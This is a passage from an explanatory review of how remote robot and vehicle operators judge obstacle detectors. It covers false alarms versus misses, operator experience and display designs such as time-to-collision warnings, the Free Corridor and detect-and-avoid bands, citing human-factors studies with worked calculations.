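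The camera position had no significant overall effect on collisions, but it mattered in fog without boxes. The average score there was 0.36 from the driver's viewpoint, and 0.23 and 0.65 from two raised viewpoints. With boxes, all three averaged 0.12. One raised camera was meant to look straight down and the other from above and behind the shuttle, but the paper's list of camera settings appears to swap them, so it is unclear which was worse.

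Research that Schrank and colleagues review suggests that the driver's view is better for recognising objects but distorts distances, while a view from directly above shows distances accurately but makes objects harder to recognise and hides their height. An operator deciding whether something is steam would therefore want the driver's view, and one deciding whether the robot can fit past a barrier would want the view from above.

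The boxes improved judgement by giving operators information from the vehicle's other sensors, but this also makes operators less independent of the controller. If the sensors missed a cyclist in the fog, no box would appear, and an operator who had come to expect boxes might be less likely to look for cyclists. Schrank and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the boxes.

The participants were not professional operators, and Schrank and colleagues acknowledge that some may have taken risks because a simulated crash has no consequences. Choosing a gap in traffic also requires people to judge distance and speed, which they do not need to do to recognise a stationary cloud of steam. A designer applying the expected-cost rule therefore cannot get the error rates m and g for false obstacles from this experiment.

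### Experience and confidence

More experienced operators tend to wait longer before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University. Twenty-seven people watched recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then simulated how much more of the tunnel the robot would explore. The researchers classed eleven participants as novices, eleven as intermediate and five as experienced.

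Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The other two groups waited until closer to when the robot was actually stuck. Their waypoints led to significantly more exploration than the robot achieved alone, but the novices' waypoints did not.

In one tunnel, the robot explored more on its own than it did after people intervened. It had no serious difficulty there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already visited over a short unexplored one. Most interventions came when the robot didn't need help, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this choice.

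Under the expected-cost rule, waiting can be right. If the robot is likely to free itself within a few seconds, staying stopped does little harm, and even a slight risk of making things worse rules out an override. After the second tunnel, one of the experienced participants said the robot might have recovered if they had been more patient.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices' confidence ratings averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants' 6.8. Intermediate participants averaged only 4.2, although they did better than the novices. Giving more weight to confident operators would therefore have favoured novices over intermediate participants. Only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence.

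The differences between groups are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The analysis of when people intervened appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which tends to overstate statistical significance. The experienced group was also very small. The failures were mostly dead ends, narrow passages and slopes, not objects the robot had misidentified.

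Most participants, particularly novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Relying on these requests would reduce early interventions, but the robot would not ask for help with an obstacle its controller had missed.

### Why robot and operator judge the same ground differently

A robot and its operator can disagree about a patch of ground because they have different information. The robot measures the ground directly and continuously, while the operator gets a delayed and incomplete picture and pays attention to only part of it. Feng and colleagues distinguish whether the robot can physically cross the ground from whether crossing it is acceptable to the operator, and a teleoperated robot has to combine both judgements.

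Some of the evidence never reaches the operator. If the wheels begin to slip on a slope, the robot's sensors can detect the change in vibration, while the camera picture may still show firm, dry ground. An operator who sent the robot on because the slope looked safe would be ignoring the better evidence. The operator is the better judge of tall grass, although neither the operator nor the controller can tell whether a rock is hidden in it.

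Attention and workload add to the disagreement. An operator comparing a map with a camera picture may look straight at a hazard without recognising it. Feng and colleagues say that a heavy workload makes operators' judgement less consistent, rather than simply more cautious or more reckless, because they rely on whatever stands out most. The same operator might accept a slope in the morning and reject a similar one in the afternoon.

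Feng and colleagues propose several measures of how well the two judgements match. One compares the thresholds at which the human and the robot refuse to go on:

A = max(0, 1 − |τ_h − τ_r|/Δτ).

Here τ_h is the human's threshold, τ_r is the robot's, and Δτ sets the scale. Suppose the robot refuses slopes steeper than 20 degrees, the operator accepts slopes up to 26 degrees, and Δτ is 10 degrees. Then A is 0.4, and they disagree only about slopes between 20 and 26 degrees. A designer could use this to find where disagreements will arise, but not to tell which threshold is right. Feng and colleagues also warn that too much agreement can be a sign of poor collaboration. An operator who always accepts the robot's threshold adds nothing to the decision.

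The operator and the controller may disagree about whether to proceed even when they agree on the facts. Suppose both put the chance of a real obstacle at 2%. The controller's designers assumed that a collision is as bad as 100 needless stops, so the controller proceeds only when the chance is below about 1%, and here it stays put. The operator is trying to reach an injured person and considers a collision only as bad as 20 needless stops, which raises the limit to about 4.8%, so the operator would proceed. Better cameras or sensors would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much damage to the robot is worth risking to save time.

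## How false alarms and missed obstacles change operators' responses

An operator's response to an obstacle judgement also depends on how often the controller has been wrong before. Someone whose robot has already stopped for steam ten times that day will probably take the next stop less seriously than someone seeing it for the first time. Designers influence this through the detector's threshold, which determines whether the operator sees more false alarms or more missed obstacles.

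### Setting the threshold

A detector gives scenes with an obstacle higher scores on average than clear scenes, but the two sets of scores overlap. Researchers measure this separation with d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A better sensor or algorithm increases d′, but moving the alarm threshold does not.

The table shows how the threshold affects the errors of a hypothetical detector with a d′ of 4.65, assuming that its scores for scenes with and without obstacles follow bell curves of the same width. The detector processes 100,000 scenes, 100 of which contain an obstacle.

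| Chance of an alarm in a clear scene | Obstacles missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 89% |

With the 1% setting, the detector finds 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in only 1% of clear scenes, yet about ten out of eleven alarms are false. The reason is that clear scenes outnumber obstacles by 999 to 1. If b is the share of scenes with an obstacle, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is

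bh/(bh + (1 − b)f) = (0.001 × 0.99)/(0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

If one scene in ten contained an obstacle, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A trial on a crowded test course can therefore make alarms seem much more trustworthy than they will be in service.

Alarms this unreliable occur in practice. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from an air traffic system in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false.

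### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

Under the expected-cost rule from the previous section, an operator facing an alarm with a 9% chance of being right should override it if a collision is less than about ten times as bad as a needless stop. If a collision is worse than that, as it usually would be for a car, the operator should obey the alarm unless other evidence shows the way is clear.

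Checking the camera picture provides that evidence but takes time. The Karlsruhe participants needed about 28 seconds to assess each scene. At that rate, an operator would spend about five minutes checking alarms for every real obstacle, and could not watch other robots meanwhile. Learning to respond slowly, or not at all, is therefore partly rational. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an American study, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined.

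Ignoring such an alarm completely would still be a mistake if checking the scene takes little effort, because the alarm raises the chance of an obstacle from 0.1% to 9%. Silence is even more informative, because with the 1% setting only about one silent scene in 99,000 contains an obstacle. An operator therefore has good reason to doubt this detector's alarms while trusting its silence.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of response

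In papers from 2001 and 2004, the warnings researcher Meyer argued that false alarms and misses affect different behaviours. False alarms reduce compliance, so operators respond to alarms more slowly or not at all, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce reliance, so operators keep checking the scene while the alarm is silent and have less attention for other work.

If the effects of false alarms and missed obstacles are independent, false alarms should not change what operators do when there is no alarm. An operator whose robot often stops for steam but has never missed a kerb would check the stops carefully and otherwise leave the robot alone.

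Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this with 39 student pilots in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them with its camera, looked for small camouflaged targets on the way and monitored gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred during the flights, each lasting 30 seconds.

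One group of pilots had no alerts and another had perfect ones. The other two groups had alerts that Wickens and colleagues describe as 60% reliable. One set of alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
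| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alert system erred mostly by giving false alarms took four times as long to look at the gauges after an alert as pilots whose system erred mostly by missing problems. They then spent about seven more seconds checking that the alert was real. Pilots with the miss-prone system looked promptly when an alert sounded but watched the gauges more when it was silent. Both results fit Meyer's account, although the difference between the groups in how many camouflaged targets they found was only marginally significant.

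At low workload, every group detected every failure. But when pilots were busy with the camera, both imperfect alert systems led to worse detection than no alerts.

One result fits the account less well. When no alert was sounding, pilots whose alert system gave mostly false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made them distrust the whole system. But the system had also missed a failure, so some extra checking was justified.

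### When false alarms damage both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) removed that ambiguity in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge for failures. They had to identify a failure by working out whether the reading had left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. Each student completed 80 test trials, half of them with a failure.

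There were again four groups. In the perfect-alert group, a synthetic voice announced all 40 failures and nothing else. In the false-alarm group, it announced all 40 but also spoke on 32 trials without a failure. In the miss group, it announced only eight failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error their system made.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | False alarms | Misses |
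|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Students' ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms did more harm than misses on both measures, and students who received false alarms did worse than students with no alerts. Misses did not reduce compliance, since the miss group responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as the group with perfect alerts.

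False alarms made the students rely less on the alert system's silence. In the false-alarm group, silence always meant that the gauge was normal, so the students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until an alert came. But their tracking error before any alert averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with perfect alerts or none. The miss group averaged 182, which did not differ significantly from the false-alarm group.

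Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent voice may have been distracting. False alarms may also be easier to notice than misses, so people conclude that the system is generally bad without considering which way it errs. Finally, students may have watched the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly, but their slow responses count against this explanation.

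The false-alarm group rejected 65% of the false alarms but also 7% of the true ones. If these alarms had been obstacle stops, the students would have freed about 21 of 32 needlessly stopped robots and sent about three of the other 40 into an obstacle. Overriding at these rates is worthwhile only if a collision is less than about seven times as bad as a needless stop. The comparison is loose because reading a deliberately awkward gauge and recognising steam are different skills.

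### When more false alarms help

A third experiment, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), produced a different result. Student pilots performed a tracking task while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to report any that would come within three miles. Alerts helped them but were wrong about a quarter of the time.

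Twelve pilots used a system whose errors were half false alarms and half misses. Another twelve used a system with a lower alarm threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts more accurately (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and had lower tracking error (245 compared with 274), as Meyer's account would predict for people who could rely more on the absence of an alarm. The cry-wolf effect was small, with the second group responding about a second slower when tracking was easy and no slower when it was hard.

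Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a 4:1 ratio of false alarms to misses can be justified. They cannot fully explain the large gain in accuracy. The second system's own d′ was slightly higher (1.54 compared with 1.33), but they doubt that this was enough to explain the gain. The two groups also had different pilots.

The share of true alerts doesn't explain why this result differs from the drone study. In the drone simulation, when most of the system's errors were false alarms, nine of its twelve alerts (75%) were still true. That is slightly more than the 70% in the cockpit study, and the student study had 56%.

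Time is a more likely explanation. An aircraft's course becomes clearer as it approaches, so a pilot who hesitates after an alert has better evidence when they respond. When a gauge has already left its permitted range, hesitating only delays the response. The drone pilots also had to leave a demanding camera task to check an alert, whereas the traffic map was always visible beside the tracking task.

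The studies also compared different kinds of systems. The cockpit experiment compared a system prone to false alarms with one that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. It did not test a system that mostly missed conflicts, so it shows that lowering a neutral threshold can help, but not that false alarms are generally less harmful than misses.

A stopped robot resembles the cockpit task in that the scene may change while the operator looks. For example, steam may thin or a bag may blow away. False alarms then waste time but need not lead to worse decisions. A moving robot approaching a kerb is closer to the drone task, because the alarm is useful only if the operator responds quickly. A designer might therefore reasonably accept more false alarms when the robot has already stopped than when the operator must brake.

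None of these experiments involved events as rare as one scene in 1,000. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the small cry-wolf effect they found could grow when fewer than half of alerts are true, which can happen when real conflicts are very rare.

Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that an alerting system that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. This often-cited minimum also calls for caution when obstacles are rare, because overall reliability is then a poor guide to a detector's usefulness. The detector in the worked example is right in 99% of scenes, although 91% of its alarms are false, while a broken detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of scenes.

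### Graded alerts

A graded alert distinguishes probable dangers from possible ones. In principle, an operator could respond at once to a probable danger and finish another task before checking a possible one.

Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level version with the same pilots. Besides the ordinary alert, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, a distance at which it was hard to tell a conflict from a near miss. The extra level brought no overall benefit. In the first experiment it increased tracking error from 265 to 282. It made responses faster when tracking was easy but slower when tracking was hard, which is when an operator would need the most help.

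Earlier studies were more favourable to graded alerts. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that graded alerts improved participants' responses to the alerts when they were also doing a difficult tracking task. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that graded alerts made a visual search more accurate, but their participants had no other task. Because the studies disagree, there is little reason to expect a third alert level to solve the problem of false obstacles.

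A "possible obstacle" message does not help when the detector is confident and wrong, and neither does a steering motor that pushes harder when the automation is confident. The message would be more useful for weak detections, such as a thin branch or a distant reflection.

### Operators who also control robots

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) studied alerts for someone who operates a robot while doing another job. Twenty-four students each acted as the gunner of a simulated armoured vehicle. In each 15-minute run, they looked for ten hostile and ten neutral people around the vehicle, used a ground robot to find other targets, and answered spoken questions every 33 seconds. For the robot task, they watched the robot's video, supervised the robot as it drove itself, or drove it with a joystick.

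An automatic system signalled the direction of hostile targets around the vehicle with a symbol on the screen and a vibration at the waist. For half the students, it indicated all ten targets but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it indicated two of the ten and gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence rate both versions as 60% reliable.

| Average share of targets found | Watching robot's video | Supervising robot | Driving robot |
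|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, false-alarm system | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile, miss system | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Neutral, false-alarm system | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Neutral, miss system | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Robot's targets, false-alarm system | 91% | 64% | 77% |
| Robot's targets, miss system | 91% | 74% | 64% |

Neither system ever indicated the neutral people, so the number a student found roughly measures how much they looked around the vehicle unprompted. Students with the miss system found more neutral people on average, which suggests they checked the scene more for themselves. But when students drove the robot, those with the miss system found fewer of the robot's targets. Chen and Terrence take this as support for the idea that misses draw attention away from other work only when that work is demanding.

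These averages combine opposite results from students with high and low attentional control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks. Before the runs, the students had answered 21 questions about how well they could do this. Those with high scores did better with the miss system, both as gunners and with the robot, while those with low scores did better with the false-alarm system.

Chen and Terrence suggest that students with low attentional control depended on the alerts because they found it hard to do several things at once. This helped them when the system indicated every target but hurt them when it missed eight out of ten. Students with high attentional control relied more on their own search, so the system's misses affected them less. They also complied less with the system that gave false alarms, and found fewer targets than they would have if they had followed every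 alert.

Operators with high and low attentional control scores did not differ in how much they said they trusted the system, so asking operators about trust might not show who relies on it too much. Chen and Terrence also saw signs that low scorers relied on the system more as their workload increased, but they had too few participants to test this. Attentional control may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, but it would be premature to choose a threshold for each operator from a questionnaire, because scores were only fairly weakly related to performance in Chen and Terrence's previous experiments.

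The students who scored higher on tests of spatial ability, which involved comparing rotated cubes and finding hidden patterns, found more hostile targets.

The two systems also differed in ways the 60% figure doesn't reflect. The false-alarm system gave the direction of every hostile target, while the miss system gave almost no help. The alerts were about people to shoot at, not obstacles in the robot's path. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how alarms compete with robot control for attention than of whether an operator would override a stop.

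### Several robots

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) comes closer to the problem of overriding a robot's judgement. Operators managed four simulated ground robots with RoboLeader, software that recommended new routes as circumstances changed. Its recommendations were either 60% or 90% reliable. Its errors were either mostly false alarms, which required operators to reject needless route changes, or mostly misses, which required them to notice when a change was needed.

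The type of error affected how well operators found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Chen and colleagues say all three tasks depend on visual scanning, which Wickens and colleagues had measured directly in the drone study. Operators with higher spatial ability were better at finding targets and editing routes. According to the Army report on the experiment, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, attentional control mattered more for secondary tasks, such as answering messages and monitoring gauges.

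A review in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a similar study by Levinthal and Wickens, in which people controlled two or four drones. When the aid was 60% reliable, giving three false alarms for every miss reduced compliance and increased reliance, while giving three misses for every false alarm had the opposite effect. This supports Meyer's account more closely than the student study did, but false alarms still slowed responses more than misses did.

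The review also covers an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which an aid for controlling drones needed the operator's consent before acting. Even when the aid was right 95% of the time, participants had a higher workload because they double-checked it. Anyone who expects one operator to supervise several robots has to allow time for this checking.

### Operators settle into habits

People also change how they respond as they gain experience. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do a tracking task and check photographs from a simulated surveillance drone for people, with an alarm to alert them. Each student completed 100 ten-second trials and could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant leaving the tracking task. The alarm was right 70% of the time when it sounded and 84% of the time when it was silent.

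Students followed 29% of alarms without checking in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. When no alarm sounded, the share of trials in which they accepted this without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Their tracking improved and their scores for detecting threats stayed about the same, so checking less seems to have been a sensible use of attention on this task.

The 54% figure describes few individual students. By the end, about 15 students acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking, and about as many did so for less than 10%. When no alarm sounded, twenty almost always accepted the silence without checking, and six almost never did. A robot operator who behaved like those twenty would miss most of the obstacles that the controller missed, even if one click would show them clearly.

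The students formed these habits in less than 20 minutes of trials, with feedback after each one. Remote operators often don't find out whether a stop was necessary, so their habits could form more slowly and match the controller's actual error rates less closely.

### Recent studies

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to vary false alarms and misses for remote operators, so most of the evidence in this section is more than ten years old and comes from student participants. Human attention has not changed since then, but detectors and control rooms have, so the older studies indicate the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

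*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) used warnings in a more realistic robot task. Sixteen people supervised a robot that could drive itself or take manual commands. A sound warned them when the measured level of a difficulty, such as radiation or noise in the laser scanner, rose. Their training covered when to take over.

*An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) reports that operators navigated 23% faster when they could feel the direction of nearby obstacles. The researchers attribute this to operators leaving the robot's immediate surroundings to the warning system, so that they no longer had to scan the edges of the video constantly. In Meyer's terms, the gain in speed came from reliance. If the system failed to detect a low kerb beside the robot, an operator driving this way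 would be less likely to see it.

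## How to show the operator a predicted collision

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent leaves the operator to work out what the controller has detected and how much time remains before the predicted collision. A display can add as many as five pieces of information.

| Information | Where the software gets it | How a display can show it |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller has detected | Object list or occupancy grid | Boxes or coloured cells over the video |
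| Where the robot is heading | Its speed and steering, fed into a model of its motion | A path over the video |
| How soon contact would come | Distance and closing speed | A countdown, a colour or a sound |
| How certain the detection is | The detector's confidence score | A percentage, or a solid or dashed outline |
| What the controller will do next | The planner's chosen path and speed | A planned route, or a message such as "stopping" |

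The robot's heading depends only on its own motion, so a path display stays accurate when the detector mistakes steam for an obstacle. The boxes, countdown and confidence score depend on the detection, and they look equally precise whether the detector has found steam or concrete. Showing the controller's next action mainly prevents confusion. If a robot arm stalls and the display reads "stopped for obstacle", the operator has less reason to suspect a lost connection and move the joystick forcefully.

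### Time to collision

Time to collision is the distance d to an obstacle divided by the closing speed c, the rate at which that distance is shrinking:

TTC = d/c.

A shuttle travelling at 3 m/s towards a parked van 12 m away will hit it in 4 seconds at that speed. If the obstacle is instead a pedestrian walking towards the shuttle at 1 m/s, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the time falls to 3 seconds. This calculation assumes that nobody changes speed, so the predicted time jumps whenever the operator brakes or accelerates.

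It also assumes that the robot is on course to hit the obstacle. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s is 10 m short of a bollard that stands 3 m to one side of its path. The straight-line distance is 10.4 m and is shrinking at 1.9 m/s, which gives a time to collision of about 5.4 seconds, although the robot will pass the bollard with 3 m to spare. The software therefore also has to calculate the closest approach. If p is the obstacle's position relative to the robot and w is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at

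t* = −(p · w)/|w|²,

and the distance at that moment is |p + wt*|. Here that gives 5 seconds and 3 m, so no warning is needed.

Slow approaches cause the opposite problem. A robot whose centre is 0.6 m from a wall, drifting towards it at 2 cm/s, has a time to collision of 30 seconds even though it is only 10 cm outside a 0.5 m safety margin. Aircraft systems deal with this by estimating the time until another aircraft comes within a protected distance D. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, use a formula that, for two aircraft a distance r apart and closing at speed c, amounts to

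τ_mod = (r² − D²)/(rc).

For the drifting robot, this formula gives about 9 seconds. The robot actually reaches the margin in 5 seconds, so the formula is only approximate, but 9 seconds is a far better basis for a warning than 30.

To be useful, a warning has to come early enough for the operator to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the time to collision when the warning appears must be at least

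t + v/(2a),

where t is the total delay and reaction time, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. With the earlier values of 1.8 seconds and 4 m/s², this is 3.05 seconds at 10 m/s but 2.05 seconds at 2 m/s. A fixed threshold of 2.5 seconds would be too late for the faster vehicle and would give the slower one more warning than it needs.

### The Free Corridor

*Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles* (Tang Chen, 2015) describes the Free Corridor, a path display Chen developed at the Technical University of Munich. Over the video, the display draws the area the car would pass through if it began emergency braking at that moment. The operator's task is to keep this area clear of obstacles. If the mobile connection then fails, the car can brake within an area the operator has just seen to be empty.

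In simple terms, the corridor's length is

s = vt_r + v²/(2a),

where t_r is the time the car takes to detect that it has lost the connection. Its shape depends on the steering. A car with 2.8 m between its axles and its front wheels turned 10 degrees follows a circle with a radius of about 16 m, so a corridor 4.6 m long ends about 0.7 m to the side. Tang Chen builds the path from circular arcs and clothoids, which are curves that tighten steadily, as a car's path does while the driver is turning the wheel.

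In the next table, the car is assumed to need 0.3 seconds to detect the lost connection and to brake at 4 m/s². The last column gives the stopping distance if the operator has to notice an obstacle and brake, allowing 1.8 seconds for delay and reaction.

| Speed | Length of the corridor | Distance if the operator brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 12.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 15.5 m | 30.5 m |

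The corridor shows the distance the car needs to brake by itself after losing its connection, so an obstacle that has reached the end of the corridor is much too close for the operator to stop in time. A designer who wanted to help operators brake for obstacles would have to add a second, longer outline. Both outlines would have to be longer on a wet road. If the car could brake at only 2 m/s², for example, the corridor at 10 m/s would be 28 m long.

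Tang Chen's simulations and trials with an experimental car showed that the car could reach a safe state after losing its connection. This result doesn't establish whether operators can keep the corridor clear in traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a version that also adjusts the car's speed to network performance. The permitted speed depends on the distance to the vehicle in front, the braking distance and the bends in the road.

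The corridor needs no obstacle detection, so it is useful when the operator and the controller disagree. It shows which patch of road matters and leaves the operator to judge whether the thing on it is steam or concrete. But the operator still sees that patch late. With a video delay of 0.25 seconds at 5 m/s, the car is already 1.25 m further on than it appears in the picture. A predictive display corrects for this by drawing the car's path from its estimated present position. In a simulation with a half-second delay, Saparia and colleagues found that the car followed the same path as in a drive without delay, with either their display or an older one, but the operator was a program rather than a person.

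Operators also misjudge speed on a screen. In several studies with volunteers, Tang Chen found that blurring the picture, playing artificial engine noise and vibrating the seat all improved the perception of speed. An operator who underestimates the speed will also underestimate how quickly the gap to an obstacle is closing, so these cues may help even without a collision warning.

### Highlighting hazards

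To draw a box around a pedestrian, the software must convert the pedestrian's measured position into a position on the screen. An object of width W at distance Z appears fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a person half a metre wide appears 50 pixels wide at 10 m and 25 pixels wide at 20 m.

The detection box and the video frame must come from the same instant. If the box is 0.2 seconds newer than the video and the person is crossing at 1.5 m/s, the box appears 30 pixels to one side and covers less than half of the person. An operator might think the detector had marked empty road and override a correct judgement.

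Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, tested hazard highlighting with 37 people at a mock control station for remotely operated shuttles. Each participant watched fifteen 30-second videos of real streets and pressed the brake if necessary. Nine videos contained a hazard, which was either unmarked, marked with a box, or marked with a box and a warning sign. The hazards were people about to step into the road, people who appeared suddenly, or only clues, such as a child's scooter lying between parked cars.

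| Average | No marking | Box | Box and warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult) | 2.74 | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| How critical the situation seemed, from 0 to 10 | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.32 |

The boxes made the task feel significantly easier without making the situations seem more dangerous. Adding a warning sign made no significant difference. Participants were also more likely to identify the hazard correctly with either kind of marking, but the effect was small (p = 0.012). When Srinivasan and colleagues analysed each type of hazard separately, only the clues showed a significant improvement. They recorded reaction times but did not report an analysis of them, so the paper does not show whether anyone braked sooner.

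Boxes around the clues also caused the most confusion. Six people found them misleading, and seven did not regard an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as hazards, even though a child could have emerged from behind them. The detector correctly identified the pushchair, but a box could not show participants why it mattered.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not set out to measure the cost of wrong or missing boxes. To do that, they would have had to include hazards that the software failed to mark, and compare how often people noticed them with and without boxes elsewhere in the picture. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose an operator notices 80% of hazards without any highlighting. With highlighting, the operator notices 98% of the marked hazards but only 60% of the unmarked ones, because the boxes draw attention away from them. If the software marks a share m of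 all hazards, highlighting helps overall when

0.98m + 0.60(1 − m) > 0.80,

which is true if m is above about 53%. Software that marked 95% of hazards would cut the operator's misses from 20% to about 4%. But about half of the remaining misses would be hazards that the software had not marked, although these were only one hazard in twenty. Highlighting could therefore prevent many collisions and still make the operator a worse backup for the detector.

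The fog experiments by Schrank and colleagues, in which boxes reduced collisions, are stronger evidence for highlighting than the Coburg ratings. Both studies tested whether people notice something real. A box around steam can help the operator only if it leaves the inside visible. A thin outline lets the operator see what set off the detector, while a solid warning symbol would cover it.

### Displays that suggest a manoeuvre

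Engineers have studied collision displays most thoroughly for remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot on the ground cannot see other traffic from a cockpit, so the aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilot in time to stay "well clear" of them. In NASA's simulations, an aircraft was no longer well clear if τ_mod, an estimate of the time to closest approach, fell below 35 seconds while the predicted horizontal miss distance was under 4,000 feet (1.2 km) and the vertical separation was under 450 feet (137 m).

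Mueller and colleagues compared four displays with sixteen military pilots of remotely piloted aircraft. Each pilot flew one simulated mission per display and met six to eight other aircraft on each. They had to spot the conflict, agree a manoeuvre with an air traffic controller and send it to the aircraft. The displays were as follows:

- The basic display showed the position and height of other aircraft and gave alerts, but did not suggest what to do.
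- The vector planner added an arrow that the pilot could turn to any heading. The arrow changed colour to show the alert that the heading would lead to.
- Stratway+ showed the same kind of information all the time, as yellow bands around the compass and beside the altitude scale. It also used green bands to mark the best way out when a loss of separation was unavoidable.
- Omni Bands graded the bands by severity, with dashed yellow, solid yellow and red.

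To calculate a band, the software tries a range of headings. For each one, it predicts where the aircraft and its neighbours would be over the following seconds, and colours the heading according to the worst alert in that time. A common shortcut is to assume that the aircraft can change heading instantly. By the time a real aircraft has finished turning, a heading that looked clear may no longer be clear, so Mueller and colleagues suggest simulating the turn as well.

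| Display | Conflicts in which the pilot lost separation | Total severity of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Just under 20% | 34.4 |
| Vector planner | About 10% | 30.9 |
| Stratway+ | 6% | 18.8 |
| Omni Bands | 4% | 3.7 |

The severity index combines how close the aircraft came with how long they stayed too close. None of the losses became a near mid-air collision. Both band displays led to significantly fewer losses than the basic display (p = 0.016 for Stratway+ and 0.001 for Omni Bands). The abstract says they did significantly better than the other displays in general, but their differences from the vector planner were not significant (p = 0.557 and 0.090). Mueller and colleagues excluded losses that they did not consider the pilot's responsibility, such as those caused by another aircraft turning at the last moment.

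Pilots with the basic display lost separation more often even when they had plenty of warning. Among conflicts with the longest warning, 70 to 80 seconds, they lost separation in 25% (9 of 36), compared with 8% (8 of 96) for pilots with the other three displays. These losses happened because pilots chose manoeuvres that were too small or turned back towards their route too early. When the warning was shorter than 10 seconds, the rates were 73% with the basic display and 45% with the others. Pilots with band displays could watch a red band growing towards their current heading, so they were often ready to act when the alert came.

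Half of the pilots flew with simulated sensor errors. The errors had no significant effect on the number of losses, but they produced false alerts. Aircraft passing safely 500 feet above or below seemed to jump up and down, repeatedly crossing the 450-foot limit, and some pilots manoeuvred around them unnecessarily. On average, the simulated altitudes jumped about half as much between measurements as those in the flight tests that Mueller and colleagues used for comparison, so a real system could cause more unnecessary manoeuvres.

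### Faster responses and ready-made answers

An earlier NASA study, *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015), separated the pilots' response into stages. Nine pilots flew with a basic traffic display, a vector planner, software that recommended a single manoeuvre, or both the planner and the software. There was no significant difference between displays in how soon pilots contacted the controller or began to enter a manoeuvre. On average, pilots began entering a manoeuvre after 6.9 to 9.5 seconds, depending on the display.

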